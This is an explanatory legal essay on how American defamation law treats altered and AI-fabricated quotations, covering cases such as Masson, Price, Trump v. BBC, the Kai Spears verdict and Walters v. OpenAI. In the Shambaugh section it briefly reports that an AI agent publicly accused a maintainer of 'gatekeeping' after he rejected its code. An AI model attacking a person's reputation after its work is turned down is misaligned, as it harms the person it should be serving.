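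The trial judge dismissed Price's claim. According to the First Amendment Coalition, the judge reasoned that the clip had not given viewers the wrong impression, because Price was wealthy and did boast, even calling himself a "prophet of prosperity". The Ninth Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, reversed the decision because the judge should have compared the clip with what Price meant in his sermon, not with his actual wealth.

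ABC and the other defendants asked the court to reconsider. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, they argued that it should also have considered Price's many other similar public statements. The court declined. It had decided only that Price had a reasonable chance of proving the clip false, and it expressed no view on whether he could prove the rest of his defamation claim.

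A current case involves real words, as in Price, with others left out, as in Masson. In October 2024, a week before the American presidential election, the BBC broadcast a documentary containing twelve seconds of Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021. Viewers heard him tell supporters, "We're going to walk down to the Capitol", and then, apparently without a break, urge them to "fight like hell". Trump had spoken the two parts nearly 55 minutes apart. After the remark about walking to the Capitol, he had talked about cheering on senators and members of Congress. In the same speech, he said that the crowd would march there "to peacefully and patriotically make your voices heard".

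On 10 November 2026, Judge Jeffrey Kuntz, of the federal court in southern Florida, allowed Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against the BBC to proceed. Reason's *President Trump's Defamation Claim Against BBC Can Go Forward* (2026) reprints long extracts from the order. Kuntz contrasted the case with Trump's failed claims against CNN and the owner of the Wall Street Journal. In the CNN case the disputed statements were opinions, and in the Journal case the complaint was about poor investigation. Kuntz wrote that those organisations had reported a story, while the BBC had "created the story".

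The BBC described the edit as the ordinary condensing of a 70-minute speech. Kuntz disagreed, saying it "was not trimming around the edges" (Sanders, 2026, *Trump granted delay in $10 billion BBC lawsuit deposition*). He thought the long gap between the two remarks made it plausible that the BBC knew, or should have known, that the result could not be truthful.

A judge considering a motion to dismiss takes the claimant's factual allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a claim. ABC News' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026) notes that Kuntz did not rule on the merits, and that he dismissed a separate claim under a Florida law on unfair business practices. Trump still has to prove actual malice and damage, although he called the ruling a "huge victory". The trial is due to begin on 3 May 2027.

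Few people defend the edit as journalism. The BBC's chairman apologised for giving "the mistaken impression that you had made a direct call for violent action", and the broadcaster's head and top news executive resigned. The BBC still denies that it defamed Trump. These positions are consistent, because admitting that an edit was misleading does not settle whether it caused harm or whether the broadcaster was at fault.

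The parties also disagree about what to compare the edit with. According to Sanders, the BBC argues that Trump "must prove that he did not foment or incite" the attack on the Capitol. If the whole speech amounted to a call for violence, the edit may have left viewers with much the same impression as the original. WBHM's *Trump's BBC lawsuit*, a public radio report, provides some evidence for that view, noting that many people charged over the attack said they believed Trump had urged them to stop Congress from certifying the election.

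But *Price* suggests that a court should consider what Trump said in that speech, not what he may have caused. In July, Magistrate Judge Enjoliqué Lett took a middle course, deciding that the BBC could explore how the public understood the speech but could not relitigate the riot, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Judge limits BBC from relitigating Jan. 6 in Trump lawsuit* (2026). That seems right because listeners' understanding is evidence of what the words meant, though some rioters may have been reacting to other things Trump had said over the previous months.

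Trump has falsely told reporters that the words were AI-generated. People made this splice, but a court would compare the words in the same way if software had made it.

### Four versions of one sentence

The test is easier to see with a small example. The treasurer of a charity tells a reporter on tape, "We filed late because the software failed, and I should have caught it." The newspaper could print any of these:

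1. "The software failed, and I should have caught it."
2. "A software fault caused the delay, and I ought to have spotted it."
3. "We filed late, and I should have caught it."
4. "I hid the accounts."

Version 1 is a harmless cut if the article has already explained that the accounts were late. It changes nothing about the treasurer, and most editors would accept it too, although a strict one might want the cut marked.

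Version 2, which a chatbot might produce, keeps hardly any of the original wording. It breaks the Associated Press's rule against altering quotations, and an editor should correct it. Under American law, it is almost certainly not false, because a reader would think the same of the treasurer after reading either sentence.

The amount of rewording is a poor guide to how much a false quotation harms the speaker. If "should have" becomes "had" in the original, the treasurer says, "We filed late because the software failed, and I had caught it." She then seems to have known about the fault and let the deadline pass anyway.

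Version 3 uses only her own words but leaves out the software. A reader will probably think she lost track of a deadline, when she failed to notice a technical fault. She could argue that the omission makes her look bad at the main part of her job. The newspaper could answer that she accepted blame on the tape, and that readers of the full sentence would also have thought her careless. This is a close question, like "sex, women, fun". If the late filing cost the charity a large grant, the difference between forgetting a deadline and missing a fault might matter a lot to her next employer. If the late filing had no consequences, her claim looks weak.

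Version 4 fails every comparison. It attributes to her the false claim that somebody concealed the accounts, and it makes her sound dishonest. She would still have to prove that the newspaper was at fault.

### Poilievre and Shambaugh

Neither the New York Times quotation nor the Ars Technica quotation appears to have led to a court ruling, so what follows is analysis. It applies American law to Pierre Poilievre, although he is Canadian and might prefer to sue in Canada.

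In the printed quotation, Poilievre demanded that "turncoats" resign at once, but in the real speech he proposed letting constituents petition to remove them. A jury could reasonably find that difference material, and the invented version is also ruder.

Poilievre's claim would probably fail on harm, because it is hard to see who would think less of him. Opposition leaders call defectors worse things than "turncoats", and many of his supporters would have approved. He could argue that the quotation made him look as if he wanted to skip the proper process, but that argument is weak. The defectors would not have a stronger claim, because they had changed parties and "turncoat" is an opinion about that fact.

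Scott Shambaugh's case for defamation is even weaker. The invented quotations in Ars Technica were sensible warnings about AI, a subject he knew about. He had good reason to be angry, but the quotations did not make him look dishonest, incompetent or unpleasant. If anything, a reader who believed them would have thought well of him.

A slightly different false quotation could have changed that, even if the tool, the reporter's mistake and the missing check had been the same. The AI agent's post had accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" after he turned down its code. If ChatGPT had invented a quotation in which he admitted rejecting good code because he disliked the contributor, readers would have taken it as a confession that the accusation was fair. Shambaugh reviews other people's work as a volunteer, and he depends on a reputation for judging it honestly.

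### When there is nothing to compare

The *Masson* test compares a published quotation with what the speaker actually said, but a fabricated quotation often has no original to compare. If a chatbot invents a quotation from a mayor on a subject she has never discussed, a court could treat it as false because she said nothing of the kind, or it could ask whether the quotation gives a fair idea of her known views. No American court seems to have decided which approach applies to a quotation that an AI tool invented.

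An example in White's dissent supports the stricter approach. If Malcolm had written that Masson said he wore contact lenses, when Masson had said nothing about his eyes or vision, White would have dismissed the case because no jury could find the misquotation libellous. He did not ask whether Masson actually wore them. On this approach, any fabricated quotation is false, and the dispute is about whether it caused harm. *Price* also supports this approach, since the Ninth Circuit would not accept the preacher's real wealth as a substitute for what he had said.

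The case for considering a speaker's known views starts with the majority opinion. Kennedy wrote that a fabricated quotation can injure someone by indicating "a negative personal trait or an attitude the speaker does not hold". If the speaker does hold the attitude and has often said so, it is harder to argue that readers have learned something false. Kennedy also looked beyond the closest matching passage on the tapes. He found "sex, women, fun" a close question only because Masson had talked about parties and women elsewhere in the interview.

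The most defensible answer is probably that a court may consider other things the speaker really said on the same point, but not guesses about what they would have said. If Poilievre had repeatedly demanded immediate by-elections, the invented demand would leave readers with a largely true impression of him, though it would get the occasion wrong. A chatbot's guess at his position, based on his party and general style, is the kind of interpretation that Kennedy refused to protect when it appears in quotation marks. When a quotation is attributed to a particular speech, as Poilievre's was, *Price* suggests that a court should look to that speech first.

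A false quotation can be damaging even when it expresses a view the person really holds, if it puts that view in the wrong setting. Suppose a mayor once told a friend that the county commissioners were fools, and a chatbot falsely reports that she said so in a speech at a memorial service. She had the sense not to express that opinion there. Kennedy counted the fact of saying something as part of its meaning, so the mayor could argue that the quotation falsely shows her to be tactless and cruel.

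The choice of comparison will decide few cases. A claim over a harmless quotation like Shambaugh's fails under either comparison because there was no harm, and an invented confession to a crime is false under either. The difficult cases will involve ugly remarks that sound like the speaker. A language model generates text that is likely given the material it has processed about a person, so these are also the remarks it can most easily produce about someone with a history of making them. The publisher would probably also argue that one more such remark did the speaker no extra damage, and whether that argument works depends on the state.

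### Quotations from people who do not exist

An invented person, such as the "Sarah Chen" of the Electronic Frontier Foundation quoted by News-USA Today, has no reputation to lose and can't sue. But a quotation attributed to her can still defame real people in several ways.

The person an invented speaker attacks has the clearest defamation claim. If a chatbot invents a former colleague who says the treasurer hid the accounts, the treasurer can sue over the accusation. The material-change test does not help the publisher here because nobody misquoted her, so the question is whether she hid the accounts.

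The supposed employer may also have a claim, since organisations can sue over damage to their own reputations, but this depends on how the quotation makes the organisation look. If "Sarah Chen" gave sound advice about passwords, readers would be wrong about who works at the EFF but would think no less of it. If she defended covert police surveillance of protesters, donors to the EFF, a digital rights group, might well feel betrayed. The EFF's actual complaint is that fake experts weaken trust in it. That harm is real, but it is difficult to show that a quotation is defamatory if it only causes general unease about the organisation's name.

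A real person may share the name given in a false quotation, as the Aalborg University researcher Hans Estrup Andersen did with a professor quoted in Berlingske. The test is whether readers would reasonably take the quoted professor to be him, whatever the newspaper intended. A shared name is usually not enough, especially if it is common, but here the profession also matched, and colleagues might have assumed that Berlingske had got his university wrong. An American court would then ask whether the comments made him look bad. A remark about drinking water that no competent scientist would make might do so, but an ordinary one would not.

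A job title can identify someone even when the name is wrong. The newspaper might attribute "I hid the accounts" to the charity's treasurer, "Mark Bell", when no such person exists and the charity's only treasurer is the woman who blamed the software. Her neighbours, her colleagues and the charity's donors know who holds the post. Many will conclude that the reporter got the name wrong, and will believe the confession.

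## Is it negligent or reckless to publish a chatbot's quotation unchecked?

If a newspaper misquotes a treasurer as saying "I hid the accounts", the treasurer has to prove both that the quotation was false and that the paper was at fault. No American court appears to have decided how the fault rules apply to a reporter who trusted a chatbot's quotation, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about tapes, tip-offs and anonymous sources. Those cases suggest that publishing the quotation unchecked will usually be negligent, which would be enough for the treasurer. A mayor misquoted in the same way would have to prove recklessness, and would probably lose unless something had made the reporter doubt the quotation.

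### Public and private plaintiffs

Mayors are public officials and Pierre Poilievre is a public figure, so they would have to prove actual malice, meaning a knowing or reckless falsehood. They would need clear and convincing evidence of it, a heavier burden than showing that it is more likely than not. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court threw out an Alabama verdict against the newspaper.

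In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court let each state set its own standard for defamation suits by private people, provided it required some fault. Most states chose negligence. But if the story was about a matter of public concern, a private person who proves only negligence can't collect punitive damages.

Someone who joins a public debate can become a public figure for statements connected with that debate. The media lawyer Michael Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, reports that a Georgia judge treated the radio host Mark Walters as this kind of public figure when he sued OpenAI. Getting caught up in a news story is not enough by itself, as the media commentator Dan Kennedy (2026) explains in *Public figures, private figures and why the difference matters*. Scott Shambaugh's status is arguable, because an AI agent's attack pulled him into a controversy he had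 not started, but he then wrote about it for a wide audience.

### An honest mistake that cost $9.25 million

The Times lost another case in Alabama in August 2026. In March 2023, it had wrongly reported that Kai Spears, a University of Alabama basketball player, was in a teammate's car at the scene of a shooting that killed a 23-year-old woman. Spears was on his way back to his dorm at the time. The passenger was a team manager, according to the sports media site Awful Announcing. The error involved neither AI nor a false quotation.

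The Alabama Supreme Court's *The New York Times Company v. Kai Spears*, an April 2026 ruling on confidential sources, describes how the paper came to name Spears. One source told the reporter, Billy Witz, that Spears was the passenger. A second said only that "someone with Alabama was in the car". Spears would not comment, because the university had told its players not to discuss the shooting with the media. His father said unequivocally that Spears had not been the passenger. Witz replied that the paper would name Spears unless he gave an interview, and the paper named him.

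The Times argued that the article had portrayed Spears as a potential victim. Reason's *Alabama Basketball Player's Libel Lawsuit Against New York Times Can Go to a Jury* (2026) reprints parts of the rulings against the Times. One judge thought that an ordinary reader of the whole article could conclude that Spears "was somehow complicit in the shooting". The Times also argued that the article was substantially true because Spears had been with the driver earlier that night.

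On 20 August 2026, after a nine-day trial, the jury awarded Spears $9.25 million. Judge Annemarie Carney Axon had treated him as a private individual. According to Kennedy, both sides had accepted this before the trial, so Spears needed to prove only negligence to win his libel claim.

Mark Mayfield, a retired journalism professor, testified for Spears as a paid expert. BirminghamWatch's *The UA journalism professor vs. The New York Times* (2026), a commentary by a friend of his, lists his criticisms. Mayfield objected that the source who named Spears had only second-hand knowledge. He also objected that the Times published less than three hours after sending the university questions with no deadline, although the story was not urgent, and that Witz questioned Spears as though it were already established that he had been in the car. Witz apologised from the witness stand but said he had followed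 the paper's standards on anonymous sources.

The Times's lawyer told jurors that this was "a case of an honest mistake". That is a weak defence against a private plaintiff, because an honest mistake can also be careless. The paper had a stronger defence against Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, who sued over a 2017 editorial that falsely linked her to a mass shooting. She had to prove actual malice, and two juries rejected her claim. Fox News' *New York Times found not liable in Sarah Palin defamation case* quotes a Times spokesperson as saying afterwards that "publishers are not liable for honest mistakes". That is roughly the law for Palin but not for Spears.

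The award included $7.5 million in punitive damages, so carelessness alone does not explain its size. In *New York Times Loses Effort to Block Kai Spears Defamation Action*, the law professor Jonathan Turley (2023) quotes Alabama's statute on punitive damages, which requires that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and also failed to publish a full and fair retraction after a written demand. The jury therefore presumably found more than negligence. Kennedy presents the verdict as an ordinary negligence case, which fits the other $1.75 million better.

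The Times said the verdict and damages were contrary to law and that it was reviewing its options, according to Associated Press' *New York Times correction over a college basketball player wrongly named* (2026). There seem to have been no reports of an appeal since. Kennedy expected the paper to challenge the punitive damages. He also thought its lawyer was leaving room to argue that Spears was a public figure, because Spears received a full scholarship the following season.

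The Times had accurately reported what an anonymous source said, but that did not protect the paper. A reporter who can truthfully say that a chatbot supplied a quotation should not expect that defence to work any better.

### Would a reasonable reporter have checked?

Lambert gives the example of a reporter who asks an AI tool about a college football player. The tool confuses him with another player of the same name, who has been arrested for drink-driving, and the reporter prints the arrest without checking. Lambert does not predict who would win a defamation suit. He advises reporters to vet AI output as they would information from any other source, and says traditional defamation principles will have to do until the courts settle the law on AI.

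One traditional way to think about negligence comes from Judge Learned Hand, who was deciding a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is reasonable if its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

If one in ten of a tool's quotations is wrong, and one in fifty of those wrong quotations would do $100,000 of damage, the expected loss from each unchecked quotation is 0.1 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $200. Playing a linked video for ten minutes to check the quotation costs much less.

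Juries don't make this calculation, and the figures are invented, but it is hard to find plausible ones that would excuse a reporter who could have opened the source with one click. The reporter has also read the quotation before deciding whether to check it. An unchecked confession carries a high risk of defamation, unlike an unchecked line thanking some volunteers, which carries almost none.

A newsroom would have a better defence if it had tested its tool on its own transcripts and found that the tool copied quotations exactly. The newsroom would then have reason to think the chance of a false quotation was small. Being unable to get the source text would not help its defence much, because the reporter could have left out the quotation marks.

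### What counts as reckless

Recklessness, unlike negligence, depends on what the publisher actually believed. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a political candidate in Louisiana had read out on television a union member's false accusation that a deputy sheriff had taken money, without investigating it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the candidate, holding that failure to investigate does not prove recklessness, even if a prudent person would have investigated first. In the Masson case, the Court quoted the test from *St. Amant* that the plaintiff must show that the author "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the publication. A "high degree of awareness" that it was probably false is also enough.

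Publishers can't win simply by testifying that they had no doubts about a story. The Court in *St. Amant* said a jury might reasonably disbelieve a publisher who made the story up, relied entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call, published something wildly improbable, or had obvious reasons to distrust the informant.

In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court repeated that failure to investigate is not enough on its own to show recklessness, but held that deliberately avoiding the truth can be. An Ohio newspaper had printed a woman's accusation that Daniel Connaughton, a candidate for judge, had offered her and her sister jobs and a trip in return for their help against his opponent. Connaughton denied it. The newspaper never interviewed the sister, who could have confirmed or contradicted the story, and nobody there listened to a taped interview that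 Connaughton had supplied. The Court upheld the verdict against the newspaper.

Whether a reporter was negligent or reckless depends largely on why they did not click the link, since the published article could be identical in either case. A reporter who assumed that the tool had copied the words was negligent, but one who thought the quotation was suspiciously good and did not play the video for fear of losing the quotation was reckless.

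### Malcolm's tapes and a reporter's chat log

Plaintiffs can rarely prove directly that a writer or publisher had doubts, so they rely on circumstantial evidence. When the Supreme Court let Jeffrey Masson's claim against Janet Malcolm go ahead, it listed five pieces of evidence from which a jury could conclude that she had altered his words deliberately or recklessly.

| Evidence against Malcolm | Equivalent for a reporter who used a chatbot |
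|---|---|
| Many printed passages resembled taped ones, apart from some added or altered phrases | Often exists, but the tool may have made the changes |
| She had the tapes and no tight deadline | Exists if the source was a link or an uploaded file and the story could wait |
| She told the magazine's editor-in-chief that all the quotations came from the tapes | Exists if the reporter told an editor that they had checked |
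| Her explanations of when and where the untaped conversations took place were not fully consistent | Exists if the reporter's account changes, or the chat log contradicts it |
| Masson argued that the changes from typed notes to manuscript to galleys pointed to deliberate alteration | Exists if the log contains a paraphrase and the reporter's draft has it in quotation marks |

The second row looks the most damaging for a reporter like the one who misquoted Poilievre, whose tool had returned links to a video of the speech. The Court said that Malcolm could not claim she lacked the practical ability to compare her work with the tapes. The reporter could not claim that either. The Court treated "hot news" differently, and the Times article appeared the day after the special elections it covered, but playing part of a speech does not take long.

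Access to the source was stronger evidence against Malcolm because she had also conducted the interviews, so a jury could infer that she knew the printed words were not Masson's. A reporter who never heard the speech can't tell from memory that the chatbot's version is wrong. On its own, failing to check a source one click away is good evidence of negligence but weak evidence of recklessness.

The fifth row could matter more than it did for Malcolm, because a chat log records exactly what the reporter asked for and what came back. Mayfield reviewed thousands of pages of drafts, notes, texts, emails and depositions for the Spears case, and lawyers would certainly ask for chat logs too. If the log showed that the tool had labeled a passage as a summary, and the reporter's draft put quotation marks around it, that would be very hard to explain. But if the reporter asked for exact words and the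 tool replied with a sentence in quotation marks, the log would be the reporter's best evidence of good faith.

### Does knowing that chatbots make mistakes amount to doubt?

A plaintiff would argue that every reporter knows by now that chatbots invent quotations. Researchers have published error rates, the tools carry warnings to check their output, and many newsrooms require a check. A reporter who publishes a chatbot's quotation unchecked is therefore ignoring an obvious reason to distrust the source. The plaintiff could also compare the chatbot to the anonymous caller in *St. Amant*, since in both cases nobody takes responsibility for the words.

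The Walters ruling gives this argument some support, although OpenAI won the case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. Judge Tracie Cason decided that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI repeatedly warns that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A plaintiff could argue that if these warnings protect the company, they should also have alerted a reporter who printed the output. Riehl doubted the answer and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.

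The reporter's side would reply that knowing a tool sometimes fails is different from doubting a particular sentence. In the European Broadcasting Union's 2025 test, about one in eight answers containing quotations had a significant problem with them. Someone who knew that figure would still expect any given answer to be right, which falls far short of believing it was probably false. A warning that appears under every answer doesn't identify the bad ones. The answer Riehl received also contained contradictions and other red flags, according to Lambert, but a tidy quotation with a link may contain none.

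Newsroom policy is limited as evidence in the same way, because it shows what the reporter should have done rather than what the reporter thought, which is the question under *St. Amant*. The journalism professor Bill Grueskin drew a similar distinction in an interview with Columbia Journalism Review about the Palin case. He did not think the editing of the Times editorial amounted to reckless disregard for the truth, but called it "a reckless way to go about putting words on a page".

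The reporter has the better argument under the present rules. Unfortunately, those rules favour reporters who know little about AI. Benj Edwards covered AI for Ars Technica and would have found it hard to deny knowing about hallucinations. But he said he believed the words in his notes were Shambaugh's, and if a jury accepted that, he was not reckless. His fever would also help explain why he noticed nothing wrong, but it would help him less against a negligence claim, because a reasonable reporter who was too ill to check a quotation would leave it out.

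### Four situations

A reporter who has had no trouble with a tool before, asks it for the mayor's exact words, and prints the answer unchecked is probably negligent but probably not reckless. Recklessness is more likely if the tool's output included a warning that it could not open the source, or if the quotation is hard to believe. People seldom condemn themselves without good reason, so a surprising confession should make a reporter suspicious. If a chatbot's answer has the mayor cheerfully admitting at a public meeting to taking bribes, and no other outlet has mentioned it, a jury might well refuse to believe that the reporter had no doubts.

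If the newspaper's policy forbids using the tool this way, as Berlingske's rules did, breaking it is strong evidence of negligence. It is evidence of recklessness only if it shows something about the reporter's beliefs, for example because an editor had recently shown them false quotations from the same tool. Hiding the use of AI from an editor looks bad, but the reporter may have been worried about the rule and still believed the quotation. Obeying a policy doesn't guarantee safety either. Witz said he had followed his paper's standards, and Dan Kennedy responded that the Times should look at them again.

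An objection before publication makes recklessness much easier to prove. Courts don't usually treat a bare denial as enough, because people accused of wrongdoing often deny it. A reporter might have discounted the denial from Spears's father for that reason, though he had no obvious way to verify it. A denied quotation is different if a recording exists, because the speaker is well placed to know what they said and the reporter can check by listening to it. If the mayor's office replies "she never said that, play the video", and the reporter publishes without playing it, the case starts to look like *Harte-Hanks*. Masson claimed that he objected to errors when a New Yorker fact-checker phoned him, and that she never followed up on his request to see his quotations. She disputed this.

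Courts judge recklessness by what the publisher believed when it published, so a later refusal to correct a quotation does not make the original publication reckless. On 17 March 2023, the day after the Spears article appeared in print, the second source told Witz that he was "likely wrong". The Times stood by its reporting. Ryan Phillips, who covered the whole trial, writes in an account excerpted by Longreads that the paper added notes to the online article as denials came in. It did not publish a formal correction until 3 June. The Associated Press says the paper acknowledged its error within days, probably referring to those notes.

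The delay could still hurt the Times in other ways. Under the Alabama statute, a full and fair retraction might have spared it punitive damages. Mayfield thought its response showed "an attitude of indifference" to the harm, and jurors could take that as a clue to its attitude before publication. A publisher that reprints a disputed quotation in a book or later edition also makes a new publication, this time knowing whatever it has learned since the first. Knopf already knew that Masson considered Malcolm's profile defamatory when it published the profile as a book, and the Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide whether that made Knopf liable.

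However, someone at the publication has to know about the objection. If the Times's reporter was slow to see the Bluesky post about the Poilievre quotation, as the paper says, the delay before the correction is evidence of a poor system for receiving complaints and only weak evidence of what the reporter believed.

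## Who is liable: the reporter, the publisher or the maker of the AI tool?

Suppose a chatbot invents the quotation "I hid the accounts" and attributes it to a charity's treasurer. A freelance reporter puts the quotation in an article, which an editor approves and a newspaper prints. A second newspaper reprints the article, and a news aggregator carries it online. A month later, a different chatbot tells one of the charity's donors that the treasurer has confessed.

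The treasurer could sue almost anyone in this chain, but her chances vary a lot. According to The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* (2025), legal experts think AI developers, platforms and users could all be liable, depending on how far humans were involved. In the United States, her strongest claims are usually against the reporter and the first newspaper. No American court appears to have ordered an AI company to pay damages for a defamatory statement that its chatbot generated.

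### Repeating a defamatory statement

American law generally treats people who repeat a defamatory statement as if they had made it themselves, so a newspaper can't avoid liability by saying that the words came from a chatbot. Without this rule, anyone could safely spread a lie by crediting it to someone else. Those who merely deliver the words, such as newsagents, are liable only if they know or have good reason to suspect that the words are defamatory.

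Fox News tested the rule after the 2020 American election, when it broadcast claims that the voting machine company Dominion had helped rig the result. Fox argued that it was truthfully reporting newsworthy allegations by a sitting president and his lawyers. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Fox News Can't Dismiss Dominion's $1.6B Defamation Suit*, Fox kept broadcasting the claims after Dominion had emailed it independent evidence against them. The Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit in *US Dominion, Inc. v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2021), and Fox later settled for about $787 million.

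Fox relied on the neutral report defence, which in some places protects fair reports of newsworthy accusations even if the accusations are false. A newspaper that prints a chatbot's invention would have trouble using it. The defence assumes that somebody made the accusation and that the public has an interest in knowing it was made, but if a chatbot invented the quotation "I hid the accounts", nobody said it.

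A court considers each defendant's fault separately, even if everyone in the chain repeated the same words. The first newspaper could have phoned the treasurer, but the second may have had no reason to doubt a finished article from a publication it trusted.

### The reporter, the editor and the newspaper

A newspaper is liable for its own carelessness and usually for what its employees do in the course of their work. The Supreme Court applied the rule about employees in *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974). Joe Eszterhas, a reporter for the Cleveland Plain Dealer, had visited the home of Margaret Cantrell, whose husband had died in a bridge collapse. She was out, but his article described her expression and implied that she had refused to talk about the collapse. The Court held the publisher liable for his knowing falsehoods because he wrote the article as part of his job. Cantrell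 had sued for invasion of privacy, but the same rule applies in defamation.

The principle doesn't usually cover freelancers, since they are not employees. This makes little difference to the treasurer, who as a private person needs to prove only negligence. An editor who accepts a startling confession from a freelancer without asking for a recording has probably been negligent, and the newspaper is liable for the editor's negligence.

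Whether the reporter is on staff or freelance could make a big difference to a mayor, who has to prove actual malice. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court required proof that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind. If a staff reporter knew that the mayor's quotation was false, the newspaper would normally be liable along with the reporter. If a freelancer knew and deceived the editor, the mayor might win only against the freelancer, who probably has much less money. Freelance contracts often require the writer to cover the publisher's losses from a libel claim, too.

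The editor can be a defendant too, but suing individual editors rarely gains the plaintiff much when their employer can pay. In the Kai Spears case, a New York Times reporter made the mistake, but the jury ordered the newspaper to pay the $9.25 million (CBS News, *New York Times defamed ex-college basketball player Kai Spears*, 2026).

### Reprints and aggregators

Many American states protect a newspaper that reprints a story from a reputable news agency. The defence goes back to *Layne v. Tribune Co.*, a Florida case from 1933, and usually has four conditions:

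1. The story came from a news agency with a reputation for accuracy.
2. The newspaper did not know that the story was false.
3. Nothing in the story should have alerted the newspaper to the error.
4. The newspaper made no substantial changes.

A small newspaper can't send someone to recheck every report from Washington or Ukraine, and its readers would get much less news if it had to.

The second newspaper in the treasurer's case would have a good argument if it had received the article from the Associated Press, but a weaker one if it had copied the article from a neighbouring local paper. It would also have difficulty defending itself if it had used an AI tool to shorten the agency's article and the tool had altered a quotation, because the agency never supplied the altered words.

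The aggregator has stronger protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law that prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a federal judge applied it to the internet company AOL, which was paying the gossip writer Matt Drudge $3,000 a month for his column and had the right to edit it. The ruling protected AOL from the lawsuit but not Drudge. A publisher that reprints someone else's article on paper can therefore be liable, while a website carrying the same article may be immune.

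### Is a chatbot like a news agency?

A newspaper sued over a false quotation from a chatbot might argue that it relied on a reputable supplier, as it does when it prints agency copy. It could add that its tool had a good record. In Zhang and colleagues' medical test, several recent models copied quotations almost perfectly when they had the source text.

This argument will probably fail. Somebody at a news agency can answer for the wording of its quotations, but nobody at the AI company heard the treasurer speak. Agency stories also go to many newsrooms, so someone is likely to notice an error, whereas only one user may see a chatbot's answer.

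The makers' own warnings are an even bigger obstacle to this defence. OpenAI has warned ChatGPT's users that its answers may be false and that they should check important facts, whereas the Associated Press gives its customers no such warning about its stories. A newspaper that relied on ChatGPT would therefore struggle to show that nothing had alerted it to possible errors.

If the newspaper loses, it might try to recover the money from the tool's maker, but the same warnings would make that harder. The treasurer could also sue the maker directly. Lambert imagines a misdescribed football player suing the reporter, the newspaper and the AI platform together. According to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, delivering an answer to one user may be enough for publication if the law treats the AI company as the speaker. But the treasurer suffers little harm if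 only one reporter thinks less of her. To recover for the harm to her reputation among the newspaper's readers, she would have to argue that the company should have foreseen that the reporter would repeat the quotation. The company would reply that it had told the reporter to check.

### Why Mark Walters lost to OpenAI

In January 2024, a Georgia court refused, without explaining why, to dismiss Walters's claim over the embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented for Fred Riehl. After the two sides exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI on 19 May 2025. Lambert identifies three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient on its own.

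| Ground | Why it worked for OpenAI | Could a newspaper use it? |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact | ChatGPT had warned that it couldn't open the document, and Riehl had the real lawsuit to compare | Almost never, because newspapers present their articles as fact |
| Walters could not prove fault | OpenAI had worked to reduce hallucinations, and nobody there knew about this answer | Sometimes, but its staff chose the quotation and could have checked it |
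| Walters could not recover damages | He admitted that he had suffered no harm, and the only recipient had doubted the answer | Only if the claimant makes a similar admission or can't prove recoverable harm |

Riehl was in an unusual position, as Quinn Emanuel's account shows. The lawsuit was too recent to be in ChatGPT's training data, and the chatbot's output had stated this. Riehl also knew from experience that it could produce "flat-out fictional responses".

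None of this would be true of somebody reading the treasurer's confession in the newspaper. The newspaper chose the quotation, put it under a headline and gave no hint that it might be invented. Readers have no transcript to check it against, and many would think checking quotations is the newspaper's job.

A notice at the bottom of a newspaper's website saying that its articles may contain AI errors would not stop readers from taking a specific confession as fact. A label beside the quotation saying "We have not confirmed that she said this" would be more effective, but few editors would print a quotation with that label, and one who did would be admitting that nobody had checked it.

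The fault ground doesn't apply neatly to newspapers either. Cason rejected the argument that releasing software capable of hallucinating is enough to show negligence or actual malice. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), another law firm's analysis, suggests that a different ruling might come close to making AI companies liable however careful they were. OpenAI can't have a person check every answer before a user sees it, but a newspaper prints far fewer sentences and its editors can check the damaging ones.

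Benesch asks whether Riehl could have been liable if he had published the answer without confirming it. He almost certainly could have been, because he would have turned a doubtful answer with warnings into a plain statement of fact. If he had published it after 90 minutes, he would also have known it was false.

*Walters* is only one trial court's decision, and it doesn't settle whether the toolmaker is liable when the user believes the chatbot. Quinn Emanuel points out that companies also market these tools as powerful and accurate research assistants. A court could reasonably question whether the disclaimers should outweigh that marketing.

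### The lawsuits against Google and others

In several later cases, false answers reached more people or continued after a complaint. The table gives the latest reported stage of each main American case.

| Case | False statement at issue | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Battle v. Microsoft* | Bing merged an aerospace educator with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name | The court sent it to arbitration in October 2024 |
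| *Walters v. OpenAI* | A lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | The activist Robby Starbuck took part in the Capitol riot | The parties settled in August 2025 |
| *LTL LED v. Google* | Minnesota's attorney general had sued a solar company | A federal court returned it to state court in January 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Starbuck had faced accusations of sexual assault and had criminal convictions | A judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
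| *Keene v. Google* | The author James Keene was serving a life sentence | A judge let part of it proceed in September 2026, and Keene amended his complaint in October |

In his complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), Starbuck accuses Google of spreading "radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years. Google moved to dismiss the complaint, arguing that he had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damages. For this motion only, Google accepted that an AI tool's output can be defamatory. On 24 July, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

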